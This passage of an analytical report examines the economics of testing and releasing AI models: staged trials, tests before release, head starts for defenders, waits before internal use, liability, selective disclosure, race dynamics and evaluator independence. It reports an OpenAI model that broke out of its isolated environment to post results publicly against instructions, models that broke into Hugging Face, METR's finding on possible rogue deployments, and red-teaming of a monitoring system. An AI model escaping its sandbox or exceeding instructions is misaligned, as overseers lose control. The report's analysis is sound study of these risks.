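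A second METR report, published the same day, shows how large the lag can be. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined what Anthropic had said in August about the models it had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. Over that time, the margin would be 1.9 with a four-month doubling time and 3.6 with a two-month one. Anthropic had meanwhile finished training at least two newer models.

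## When is it better to release in stages and learn from use?

Staged release works best when use will reveal something that tests can't, a small group of users is enough to reveal it, and the developer can limit the damage in the meantime. Economists disagree about whether society should speed up or slow down the spread of AI, mainly because they make different assumptions about where information on its risks comes from.

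Some information appears only in use. In July 2026 OpenAI described an unreleased model that could work alone for long periods and that it had given to some of its staff. The staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, an internal chat service, but the instructions for its task said to post them on GitHub, a public site for code. Instead of giving up, as earlier models had, the model spent an hour looking for a hole in its isolated environment, found one and posted the results publicly. OpenAI's earlier tests had missed failures of this kind. The company paused access, built new tests from what it had learned, and then restored limited access.

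### Learning from time or from use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If disaster strikes, some sectors can't switch back. A sector should therefore switch only when its immediate gain is greater than

μ × λ × η × (loss if the sector is stuck with the technology)

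Here μ is the current chance that the technology is dangerous, λ is the rate at which disaster would strike if it is, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. As time passes without a disaster, μ falls:

μ(t) = μ(0) × e^(−λt) / (1 − μ(0) + μ(0) × e^(−λt))

Suppose μ starts at 10%, and a disaster would take ten months to appear on average. Eight months without a disaster would bring μ down to 4.8%, the breakeven point in the running example. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should be gradual, starting with the sectors that would suffer least, and that the rest should follow quickly only once society is fairly sure no disaster is coming.

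They also find that society should eventually adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster. The harm from a disaster grows with the technology's power, and when future gains are very large, a short delay gives up little by comparison. This result holds only if the harm exceeds the benefits in any sector that is stuck.

The conclusion depends on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, made mostly for simplicity, that society learns at the same rate however many sectors have switched to the new technology. Under that assumption, eight months without incident would be just as reassuring if nobody had used the technology. This is reasonable if the information comes from laboratory research or from similar AI models already in use, but wrong if the only way to learn is to watch people use this one.

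Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that the chance of discovering a danger equals the share of potential users who have the technology, so nobody can discover a danger until some people use it.

To apply this to the running example, split the AI model's useful life into two halves. In each half, a safe model in full use gains 5 and a dangerous one loses 100. If everyone uses a dangerous model in the first half, the developer discovers the danger and withdraws it for the second. With a chance of danger q, full release has an expected payoff of

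10 × (1 − q) − 100 × q

This is positive when q is below 9.1%, compared with 4.8% if the developer learned nothing from use. At 7%, the developer should release the model even though it expects to lose 2.35 in the first half, because it expects to gain 4.65 in the second. (The general formula in Gans's draft has a sign error that would put the limit at 10%, but the derivation gives 9.1%.)

In this case, releasing to half the users would leave half of the dangerous models undetected, and those models would then harm everyone in the second half. The expected payoff would be slightly below zero, worse than either holding the model or releasing it to everyone.

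The best choice changes if people who receive the model in the first half keep it regardless of what the developer learns. The developer should then release it to about 81% of users at first if the chance of danger is 3%, to about 48% if it is 5%, and to nobody if it is above about 5.7%. If the developer expected to learn nothing, it would release the model to everyone at 3% and to nobody at 5%, so the prospect of learning makes the initial release smaller in the first case and larger in the second.

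The table gives Gans's general results, compared with a case in which nobody learns anything.

| | Release can be reversed | Release can't be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning comes from use | Release faster | Slower if release already looked worthwhile, otherwise faster or no change |
| Learning comes from the lab | No change | Slower if release already looked worthwhile, otherwise no change |

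The right-hand column applies only if the developer can still keep the model from everyone else. If users can download and copy the model, releasing it to 48% of them soon makes it available to all of them.

Gans expects laboratory tests to work less well where people change their behaviour in response to AI. A test could show that a model writes good student essays, but not whether students would lose motivation or find better ways to learn. Test results are more likely to hold for technical questions, such as whether a model can write working attack code, although someone would still have to estimate how often people would use that ability.

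### How large should a trial be?

Gans's all-or-nothing answer for reversible releases comes from assuming that 1% of users provide only 1% of the chance of learning. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, allow a small trial to reveal more than that. In the first of two periods, the developer gives the AI to m people out of a population of N. The chance that this reveals its risks is

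(m/κ)^α, up to a maximum of 1

κ is the number of users that guarantees an answer. The exponent α is at most 1, and the lower it is, the more a small group reveals. In the second period, the developer either releases the AI to everyone or withdraws it.

If immediate release to everyone isn't worthwhile, the best trial has this many users, up to a maximum of κ:

κ × (α × Λ × N/κ)^(1/(1−α))

Λ is the expected benefit of learning, per person in the population, divided by the expected loss from letting one more person use the AI now. The more harm each early user might cause, the smaller the trial should be.

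In the running example, suppose the trial takes one of the model's ten useful months, a trial with 10% of users is certain to give an answer, and α is ½. A successful trial tells the developer whether the model is safe, and this is worth 8.1 over the other nine months. If the trial reveals nothing, the developer holds the model back. The model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, so the payoff without a trial is 0.

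| Users in the trial | Chance of an answer | Value if danger costs 200 | Value if it costs 2,000 | Value if it costs 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 1% | 32% | 2.55 | 2.37 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 100% | 7.99 | 6.19 | −11.81 |
| Everyone | 100% | 7.00 | −11.00 | −191.00 |

If a dangerous model would cause a loss of 200, a trial with 10% of users is only slightly better than a month of full release. At a loss of 2,000, the trial is still valuable, but full release would be disastrous. At 20,000, the best trial includes about 0.4% of users and has only a one-in-five chance of revealing anything.

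Guerreiro and colleagues turn this into a two-stage rule for a regulator:

1. Approve the AI for everyone if the expected benefit of each person's use exceeds the expected harm to the whole population. Otherwise, require a trial and limit the number of users.
2. After the trial, use what it revealed to approve full release or order the developer to withdraw the AI.

They prefer this rule to a tax on harm because developers in their model are more optimistic than the regulator about the risks. A tax would have to correct for that optimism, which the regulator can't observe, and a developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it was. Financial regulators already use a similar approach. In 2015, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority set up a scheme to let firms try new products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since done the same.

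The main weakness of the rule for dangerous AI is that it treats harm as proportional to the number of users. A trial with 1% of users doesn't cut the risk by 99% if one of them could use the model to build a weapon. A developer can reduce that risk by admitting only people it trusts, but their use won't show what criminals would do with the model. Such a trial is better for finding accidents and unexpected AI behaviour than for measuring deliberate misuse.

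A short trial can also miss slow harms. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for this by letting short-term effects differ at random from long-term ones, so the developer may remain uncertain even after a successful trial. They also assume that withdrawal ends all further harm, which it wouldn't if someone had already stolen the model.

### Testing before release and withdrawal afterwards

If a developer or regulator can withdraw a product quickly, it can accept weaker evidence before release. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) analyses this trade-off for products such as drugs and aircraft. A regulator starts with some confidence that a product is good and revises that confidence as evidence arrives. Each week of testing before approval costs money but exposes nobody to harm, while use after approval provides free evidence but harms people if the product is bad.

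The best policy uses three levels of the regulator's confidence in the product. During testing, the regulator rejects the product if confidence falls to the lowest level and approves it if confidence reaches the highest. Once the product is in use, the regulator withdraws it if confidence falls to the middle level. A regulator can therefore be right to keep a product on the market on evidence that would have been too weak to approve it.

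The running example shows how far learning from use can replace testing. In the right-hand column, use reveals any danger halfway through the model's life, and the developer then withdraws the model. The starting chance that the model is dangerous is 10%.

| Test before release | Value if use reveals nothing | Value if use reveals danger halfway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Test B (catches 50% of dangerous models) | 0 | 3.1 |
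| Test A (catches 80%) | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| Perfect test | 9.0 | 9.0 |

Test B gains value because the 5.8% chance of danger after a pass is too high for permanent release but low enough for a release that can be reliably withdrawn. Test A's advantage over Test B shrinks from 4.1 to 3.0. But learning from use can't fully replace testing, since a 10% chance of danger is too high for release without any test.

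Industries differ widely in how long they test products before approval. Henry and colleagues report that a new drug takes an average of 12 years to go from pre-clinical testing to approval in the United States, while the tests that led to approval of the Boeing 737 MAX took less than two. They argue for earlier approval when a good product would greatly benefit the public, as with vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. But early approval can go wrong, as it did with the 737 MAX, which regulators grounded in 2019 only after two crashes had killed 346 people.

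Relying on regulators to catch problems later can also discourage companies from looking for them early. *Regulation and responsible innovation*, by Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, studies a regulator that can act only once a product is on the market. If the product would stay on sale while its harm was unknown, a company that found the harm early would only expose itself to fines. If the regulator would ban the product unless the company revealed the harm, but would then fine away all the profit, the company would still gain nothing by investigating. To encourage early investigation, the regulator must depart from the policy that would otherwise be best after release, for example by limiting fines.

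### Giving defenders a head start

Giving defenders early access can reduce harm even if it reveals nothing new about the AI. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) studies AI models that help both attackers and defenders find software flaws. After finding a flaw, an attacker only has to write code that exploits it, while a defender has to write a patch, test it, release it and wait for people to install it. If both sides get the same AI at the same time, the attacker usually finishes first.

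Each step has a chance of success each week, so its average length is 1 divided by that chance. The estimated rates for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, imply these average times for a single flaw:

| Who has which AI | Attacker has working code | Defender releases a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
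| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone doubles attackers' lead over defenders from about 1.5 weeks to 3, while releasing it only to defenders puts them 1.5 weeks ahead. It then takes about nine more weeks for everyone to install the patch, and attackers can study it to find the flaw.

In the full analysis, which covers two flaws over 48 weeks, the best policy is to give defenders Mythos Preview 24 weeks before everyone else. This lowers the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release.

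Most of the inputs are estimates or assumptions:

- **Success rates** came from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, playing five security experts. It read benchmark results and estimated how often each AI would complete each step in a week.
- **The time to install patches** came from industry data, which gave an average of 63 days for software companies.
- **The cost of delay** was an assumption, because no public data exist. Landolt and colleagues set it at 0.05 a week, where a week of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw costs 1.
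- **The number of flaws** was at most three, to keep the calculation manageable.

Five characters played by one AI are likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the rates are right. When Landolt and colleagues varied the rates at random, some period of early access was still best in 95% of cases for Mythos Preview. But the typical period was 12 weeks with one flaw, half as long as with two. The analysis therefore supports giving defenders a head start more strongly than it supports any particular length for that head start.

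Anthropic gave defenders a head start by offering Mythos Preview to selected partners before any public release, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had held Mythos back from February to June. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, points out that Anthropic used the model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If partners got access only at the announcement, their head start was roughly 11 weeks.

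That is close to the 12 weeks calculated for one flaw but less than half of the 24 weeks for two, so we can't tell from the analysis whether Anthropic waited long enough. The analysis also assumes that attackers have no other source of a comparable AI. If a rival company released one, or someone stole Mythos Preview, the head start would end early. Mozilla's results are better evidence that early access helped, though they come from one organisation with the staff to fix what it found.

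The delay had a cost too. Amodei said Anthropic had probably given up much of a lead of several months over its competitors.

### Waiting before internal use

Holding a model back from the public doesn't prevent harm from its use inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that a developer's own use of a model could be dangerous, and that a model could be stolen even if it was only being stored. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were versions that had never been available to the public. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the break-in to a plane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

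Trying a model on a company's own staff first is risky, even though the group is small. Some staff work with versions that have no safeguards, and the company's models write code that goes into the next generation. A misaligned model could corrupt that work long before public release. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* therefore warns against delaying public release unless developers also delay development and internal use.

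annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposed a minimum wait in November. A developer would file a hash of each new checkpoint, a short fingerprint calculated from its exact weights, with an auditor. For a fixed number of days after that, the developer could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find in models that work for long periods, remember past work or operate in large groups.

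The rule would apply to models substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Developers could continue training during the wait. annawang argues that developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing if the rule also blocked training. In an emergency, the auditor could approve early use of one checkpoint, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

Ten calendar days include six to eight working days. That is more than SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra, but far less than the EU's standard of 20 business days. That would be enough time for automated tests and some expert work, but not always for a full time-horizon evaluation.

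A hash can show that the checkpoint in use is the one the developer filed, and when it was filed. An auditor would also need test reports and usage records to check whether anyone tested the checkpoint well and whether staff used it during the wait. The wait achieves little if the developer can start using the model on day 11 whatever the tests found.

How much a wait slows a company down depends on how often it trains new models. If it trains a better one every ten weeks, a 10-day wait leaves its researchers without the newest model for about a seventh of the time. With a 90-day wait, they would never have the newest model, because its successor would be ready before the wait ended. That would seriously slow a company that relies on AI to do research, and some supporters of a wait would consider this slowdown the main benefit.

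Anthropic adopted a narrower rule on 30 November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Safety research is exempt. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check either commitment and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at every leading developer, which would reduce the competitive disadvantage to any one of them.

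Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* suggests a different rule, under which companies could use only publicly released models for their own research. Outsiders could then see what the companies were working with. But the rule would also give companies a strong reason to release models early, which would be harmful if a model was more dangerous in public hands than inside the company.

A fixed wait also delays what the company would learn from using the model. OpenAI discovered how its long-running model behaved by letting staff use it. A company can get some of the benefits of both waiting and early use by testing a new model in isolation, then giving it to a small group under close monitoring, and then to the rest of its staff.

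### Choosing between a wait, a trial and full release

The table lists the conditions that favour each choice. They apply to internal use as well as to public release.

| | Wait | Limited trial | Full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the missing information | Tests, or experience with similar models | Use by a small group | Use by many people |
| If the model proves dangerous | Nobody can reverse the release | The developer can withdraw it from the trial group | The developer can withdraw it from everyone |
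| Harm that one user could cause | Catastrophic | Serious, but screening and monitoring reduce it | Small |
| Cost of delay | Low | High for some users, who can join the trial | High for most users |

When these conditions conflict, the harm a single user could cause should usually count most. If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, the developer could first learn of the danger from an attack, so it should wait for test results even if the delay is expensive. A model that finds software flaws is a better candidate for a limited trial, because defenders gain a lot from early access and the developer can choose which defenders get it. If the main uncertainty is whether a chatbot's new style will irritate people, the developer can release it to everyone and change the style later.

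## Why do developers and regulators value the same result differently?

A developer and a regulator can agree on how accurate a test is and still disagree about what it is worth. One reason is that the developer usually bears only part of the harm a dangerous model would do. Another is that the two may make different choices without the test.

### Private and social value

In the running example, releasing a safe model gains 10, releasing a dangerous one loses 200, and the chance of danger is 10%. Suppose the developer keeps the whole gain but bears only 50 of the loss, while the public bears the other 150. The developer's expected payoff from release is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. It therefore releases the model without a test, although society loses 11 on average.

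Test B, which catches half of dangerous models, is worth this much to the developer:

0.1 × 0.5 × 50 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 1.6

Test B is worth 0 to a regulator that would otherwise hold the model, because even a pass leaves the chance of danger too high for release. But if the developer decides, Test B raises society's expected payoff from −11 to −1.9, a gain of 9.1. Test A is worth 3.1 to the developer and 15.1 to society.

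The developer may therefore buy too little testing. If Test A cost 5, the developer wouldn't pay for it, although buying it would leave society 10.1 better off after the cost. If Test B were free and Test A cost 2, the developer would choose Test B, because switching to Test A would add only 1.5 to its payoff before the cost, compared with 6 to society's. Even a perfect test would be worth only 5 to the developer, compared with 20 to society.

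The table shows how these values depend on the developer's share of the harm. Society's gain or loss is relative to what the developer would do without a test.

| Developer's share of the harm | Choice without a test | Test B: value to developer | Test B: effect on society | Test A: value to developer | Test A: effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | Release | 1.6 | +9.1 | 3.1 | +15.1 |
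| 50% | Hold | 3.1 | −1.9 | 6.1 | +4.1 |
| 100% | Hold | 0 | 0 | 4.1 | +4.1 |

A developer that bears 5% of the harm releases the model even after a fail, so testing doesn't change its decision. If it bears 50%, Test B makes society worse off. Without a test, the developer would hold the model, but a pass makes release worthwhile for the developer while it still isn't worthwhile for everyone else. This happens at any share between 45% and 81%.

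These figures assume that the developer keeps the whole benefit of release, but in practice customers get some of it. A developer that received a quarter of the benefit and bore a quarter of the harm would make the same release decisions as society. But it would value Test A at only about 1, compared with 4.1 for society, so it could still buy too little testing.

### Liability, mandates and public funding

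Liability makes a developer pay for more of the harm it causes. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that, in their model, charging a developer for all the damage leads it to make the socially best choices about testing and release if it agrees with the rest of society about the risks. If the developer is more optimistic, even full liability isn't enough to ensure those choices. Suppose a fully liable developer thinks the chance of danger is 1% when it is really 10%. It releases the model by default and values Test A at 0.61, while the test is worth 15.1 to society.

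A company also can't pay more than it has. If paying 50 would bankrupt the developer, making it liable for all 200 would have about the same effect as the 25% row of the table.

In the same model, an unregulated developer tries its product on more users than society would choose, because most of the harm during the trial falls on other people. The developer may therefore spend too little on tests before release and rely too heavily on learning from public use.

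A regulator could instead require Test A. If the test cost 5, the developer would lose 1.9 by running it, but society would gain 10.1 overall. A developer that bore only 5% of the harm would release the model whatever the result, so requiring the test would achieve nothing. In that case the regulator would also need the power to refuse approval, as in the two-stage rule that Guerreiro and colleagues propose.

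Weak requirements can backfire. Requiring only Test B from a developer that bore half the harm would produce the loss of 1.9 in the table. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds a similar problem with safety standards. In its model, one company builds a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. A weak standard that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe than no standard would. The model concerns minimum safety levels, not tests, but it also suggests that a regulator should check how companies would respond before assuming that some regulation is better than none.

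Public funding works when the developer would act on the result but won't pay for it. A subsidy of 2 would cut the price of Test A from 5 to 3, just below the 3.1 it is worth to the developer. A government could also pay for the whole test, which costs taxpayers more but gives the developer less influence over the evaluator.

### Reputation, customers and the courts

A developer can lose more from a dangerous release than the damages it pays. Customers may leave, investors may withdraw, and regulators may impose new rules. In the example, another 40 from these losses would raise the developer's total from 50 to 90, the point at which it would no longer gain from releasing the model without a test.

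*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates an AI market in which customers, funders and a regulator all react to incidents. Bad press leads more of a company's users to consider its competitors, and the regulator imposes increasingly severe measures. The researchers built these reactions into the simulation, so it can't show how strong they are in reality. They describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses.

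Concern for its reputation best motivates a company to prevent harm that people notice and can trace to it. When a model has caused no trouble, customers can't easily tell whether the reason was safety or luck. If a criminal used AI to help make a weapon, investigators might never learn which model the criminal had used.

Fear of bad publicity can also discourage testing. Test B fails 14% of models, so if each failure cost the developer 10 in lost business, the expected cost would be 1.4 and the test's value to the developer would fall from 1.6 to 0.2. METR has acknowledged that disclosure could give developers a reason to avoid discovering risks, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*.

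Legal liability can also either discourage or encourage testing. A record of a failed test could help a victim show that the company knew of the danger, but a company that never tested might look negligent. Courts and regulators can strengthen the incentive to test by treating companies that fail to look for an obvious danger at least as harshly as those that fail to fix a known one.

### Choosing a test that will pass

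A developer that wants approval can choose a test that is just accurate enough to persuade a regulator. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) explains the logic with a prosecutor and a judge. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without evidence she acquits everyone. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions.

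The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each incriminated defendant then has a 50% chance of being guilty, and the judge convicts all 60. The judge knows how the investigation works, and the prosecutor reports every result honestly. But the judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

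The same thing can happen with AI models. Suppose a developer gains from release whether or not its model is dangerous, and a regulator approves a model only if the chance of danger is at most 4.8%, the breakeven point for society. A perfect test would lead to approval 90% of the time. The best test for the developer passes every safe model and 45% of dangerous ones:

- Of 1,000 models, 900 safe ones and 45 dangerous ones pass, so the regulator approves 94.5%.
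- The chance of danger after a pass is 45/945, which is exactly the breakeven point.
- The safe models gain 9,000 and the dangerous ones lose 9,000, so the test is worth nothing to society.

This test catches more than half of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. It would look better than Test B if judged by error rates alone.

Liability reduces the incentive to choose such a test. The developer that bears 50 of the harm would expect to gain 6.75 from this test and 9 from a perfect one, so it would prefer the perfect test at the same price. If the perfect test cost over 2.25 more, the developer would choose the weaker one, and society would miss out on the 9 it would have gained from the perfect test. A regulator can prevent this by setting a minimum sensitivity in advance. If the minimum were 90%, a test that met it and had no false alarms would be worth at least 7 to society.

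Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that nobody can hide a result, but a developer that controls publication can hide failures. Suppose it hires three evaluators to run Test A, with independent errors, and publishes only a pass. A reader who thinks there was one test would put the chance of danger at 2.4%. But a dangerous model has a 49% chance of passing at least once, so the true figure is 5.1%, which is too high for release.

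A reader who knew about all three tests would take a single published pass as a sign that the other two were fails, and would put the chance of danger at 61%. A public register of planned tests would therefore let readers learn from unpublished results. It would also help to expose a developer that weakened the evidence by testing until it got a pass.

The value of a test also depends on which models developers choose to submit. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) argues that the fixed error rates of standard statistical tests can give a provider that breaks the rules a reason to take the test anyway. Suppose developers know whether their own models are dangerous, gain 10 from approval, and bear none of the harm. A dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing Test A, so submitting it is worth 2 on average. A fee of more than 2 would deter developers with dangerous models, while those with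 safe models would still pay up to 9 because they have a 90% chance of passing. The fee would separate the two groups less well if developers were unsure whether their own models were dangerous.

### What competing firms tell a regulator

Regulators also rely on what companies tell them, and competition can make that advice less useful. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) models a regulator deciding whether to approve a new technology. The firms know how good each product would be, but they can only make recommendations that the regulator can't check. One firm, the incumbent, dominates the existing market.

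If the incumbent is the only firm developing the technology, it recommends approval only when the new product would be better than the old one, so the regulator can follow its advice. An incumbent with competitors recommends approval only if it would also win the new market. Since every firm is equally likely to have the best new product, an incumbent with four rivals recommends approval at most one time in five. Its rivals would gain from approval whenever they expected to win, even if their products were harmful, so their support is not evidence of safety.

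A regulator that prohibits new technologies by default approves fewer of them as competition grows, even though the best product available tends to improve. With enough competitors, the regulator may start approving by default, which lets some harmful products through. Callander and Li find that with fewer competitors than that, the regulator would do better to give the incumbent a monopoly. They also explore milder remedies, such as delaying competition.

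FM radio is a historical example of a regulator acting on warnings it couldn't test. In the 1930s the incumbent, RCA, told the US regulator that FM broadcasts would interfere with existing radio and with television. The regulator restricted FM, which delayed its spread by more than a decade.

Callander and Li's model doesn't apply where firms can show hard evidence. This is an argument for safety evaluations, because a result that a regulator can check is worth more when the regulator can't trust the companies' advice. However, much of what AI developers tell governments is closer to advice, such as staff opinions about an AI model or forecasts of what the next one will do. Callander and Li also assume that firms stay silent when they have nothing to gain. With three or more firms, their model has another equilibrium in which every firm tells the truth, though Callander and Li consider it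 unrealistic.

### When results make rivals hurry

More information never hurts a single decision-maker who uses it well, but it can hurt a group of competitors. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) models teams racing to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, and more safety slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster.

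Take two teams with capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, each of which regards a win by the other as no better than a disaster:

- **If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own,** each chooses a safety level of 0.5. The chance of disaster is 50%.
- **If both teams know both capabilities,** the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows, because any more caution would let its rival overtake it. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster is 67%.

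The harm comes from learning that the race is close. A leader that learns its lead is 0.1 chooses a safety level of only 0.1. If it learns its lead is 0.8, it can choose 0.8, which is safer than if it had known nothing. Knowing the lead makes the race safer whenever the lead is greater than 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time.

A later paper by Emery-Xu and co-authors, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also finds that the effect of information depends on the conditions of the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments that can only pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Greater certainty about what it takes to build the technology could then create a different danger by encouraging a confident leader to race, since it would expect to win.

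Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round, so players didn't know how long the race would be. Players who took risks endangered their own prospects. Companies that pass much of the risk on to others might be less careful, although their lawyers, staff and boards can object.

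Safety evaluations can feed such a race because many of them also measure ability. From a published score, the public can learn that a model is good at hacking, and competitors can learn how far behind they are. For example, METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed gave governments a reason to prepare sooner, but it could also have given other developers a reason to speed up.

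Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report partly because it worried that the details would help rivals move faster. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish argued that this would worsen the risks that concerned METR, and called the redactions a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. He also said the details were commercially sensitive, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

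### The case for sharing

The race models concern information about who is ahead. Information about a danger that all competitors face can have the opposite effect, because it gives each of them a reason to slow down. If a test shows that a common training method produces AI models that hide their mistakes, a rival gains little by hurrying to use it.

Sharing a test result also lets more developers benefit without anyone paying for the test again. Suppose two developers are about to release models so similar that either both are dangerous or neither is, and each developer bears a quarter of the harm from its own model. Society gains 15.1 if only one of them sees a result from Test A, and 30.2 if both see it and act on it. The developer that pays for the test still gains only 3.1, and may lose some of that if the result also helps its competitor. Developers are therefore likely to share too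 little unless a regulator requires it or they agree to exchange results.

Even when secrecy slows a race, it leaves regulators to plan with older information, and it doesn't stop competitors from testing a public model themselves. Secrecy is most useful for hiding details that would help someone copy a method, and least useful for hiding the fact that a danger exists.

A developer can often publish a result without publishing the details behind it. PulseAugur reports that METR has suggested several levels of disclosure, including sharing with government bodies, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary. A company could publish that a model had crossed a threshold and what safeguards it had added, but share the methods and detailed scores only with the government. Outsiders would then have to trust the people who had seen the methods and scores.

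### How independent are the evaluators?

That trust depends partly on how free evaluators are to report bad news. Suppose an evaluator, to stay on good terms with a developer, reported a quarter of Test A's fails as passes. Sensitivity would drop from 80% to 60%, while specificity would rise slightly to 92.5%. For a regulator that would otherwise hold the model, the test's value would fall from 4.1 to 0.3.

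There is no evidence that any major evaluator changes results in this way, but developers have leverage over evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. Evaluators need access to unreleased models, and no law requires developers to give it.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They also shared the models' unedited reasoning and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it hard to shut down.

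The companies had no right to veto the public report, which METR considered a real improvement on earlier arrangements. But the pilot still left them with considerable control:

- Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its private information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise private information about themselves. METR noted this only when it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
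- METR left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment.
- METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

The right to leave silently creates the same problem as publishing only passes. Suppose half of the companies with a serious problem leave after learning what the evaluator found. The published reports would then cover only half of the serious problems, and readers wouldn't know that anyone had left. Publishing a list of participants at the start would solve this, although some companies might then refuse to join. METR allowed silent exits because it wanted to protect its working relationships, and a pilot without Anthropic or OpenAI would have revealed much less.

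Redactions vary in importance. After METR evaluated GPT-5, staff member Lucas Sato listed what it had redacted, including longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI. He said none of it affected the conclusions. The redactions in the November report on Anthropic mattered more. According to Infobae, METR conceded that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal and that its own researchers had doubts about how to interpret the evidence.

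METR has also published criticism of the companies it works with. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February analysis of the risks from automated AI research and found that the analysis didn't adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose size, wording and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk. In October, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. These cases show that evaluators sometimes publicly criticize companies that give them access, but readers can't see any criticism that an evaluator decided not to publish.

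Money is another source of influence. METR relies mainly on donations and accepts no funding from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a large amount of free computing power from the companies it studies. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with their employees. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

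The consulting firm Accenture has a more direct conflict of interest. In September 2026, Anthropic hired it to place evaluators inside Anthropic, with access like an employee's. Anthropic pays for the work, and another part of Accenture promotes Anthropic's products to businesses. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter on evaluator independence, which said that evaluators should not have other significant business with a leading AI company or accept payment that depends on their findings.

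Accenture's sales work appears to conflict with the first of these conditions. Its deeper access could still reveal problems that an outsider would miss, so the arrangement may produce better evidence while giving people less reason to believe it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic says that funding should eventually come from a common pool or from governments, which would stop a developer from choosing an evaluator by paying it. The results would be fully protected only if the evaluator also had a right of access that the developer couldn't withdraw after a bad report.

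## Have imperfect results changed release decisions?

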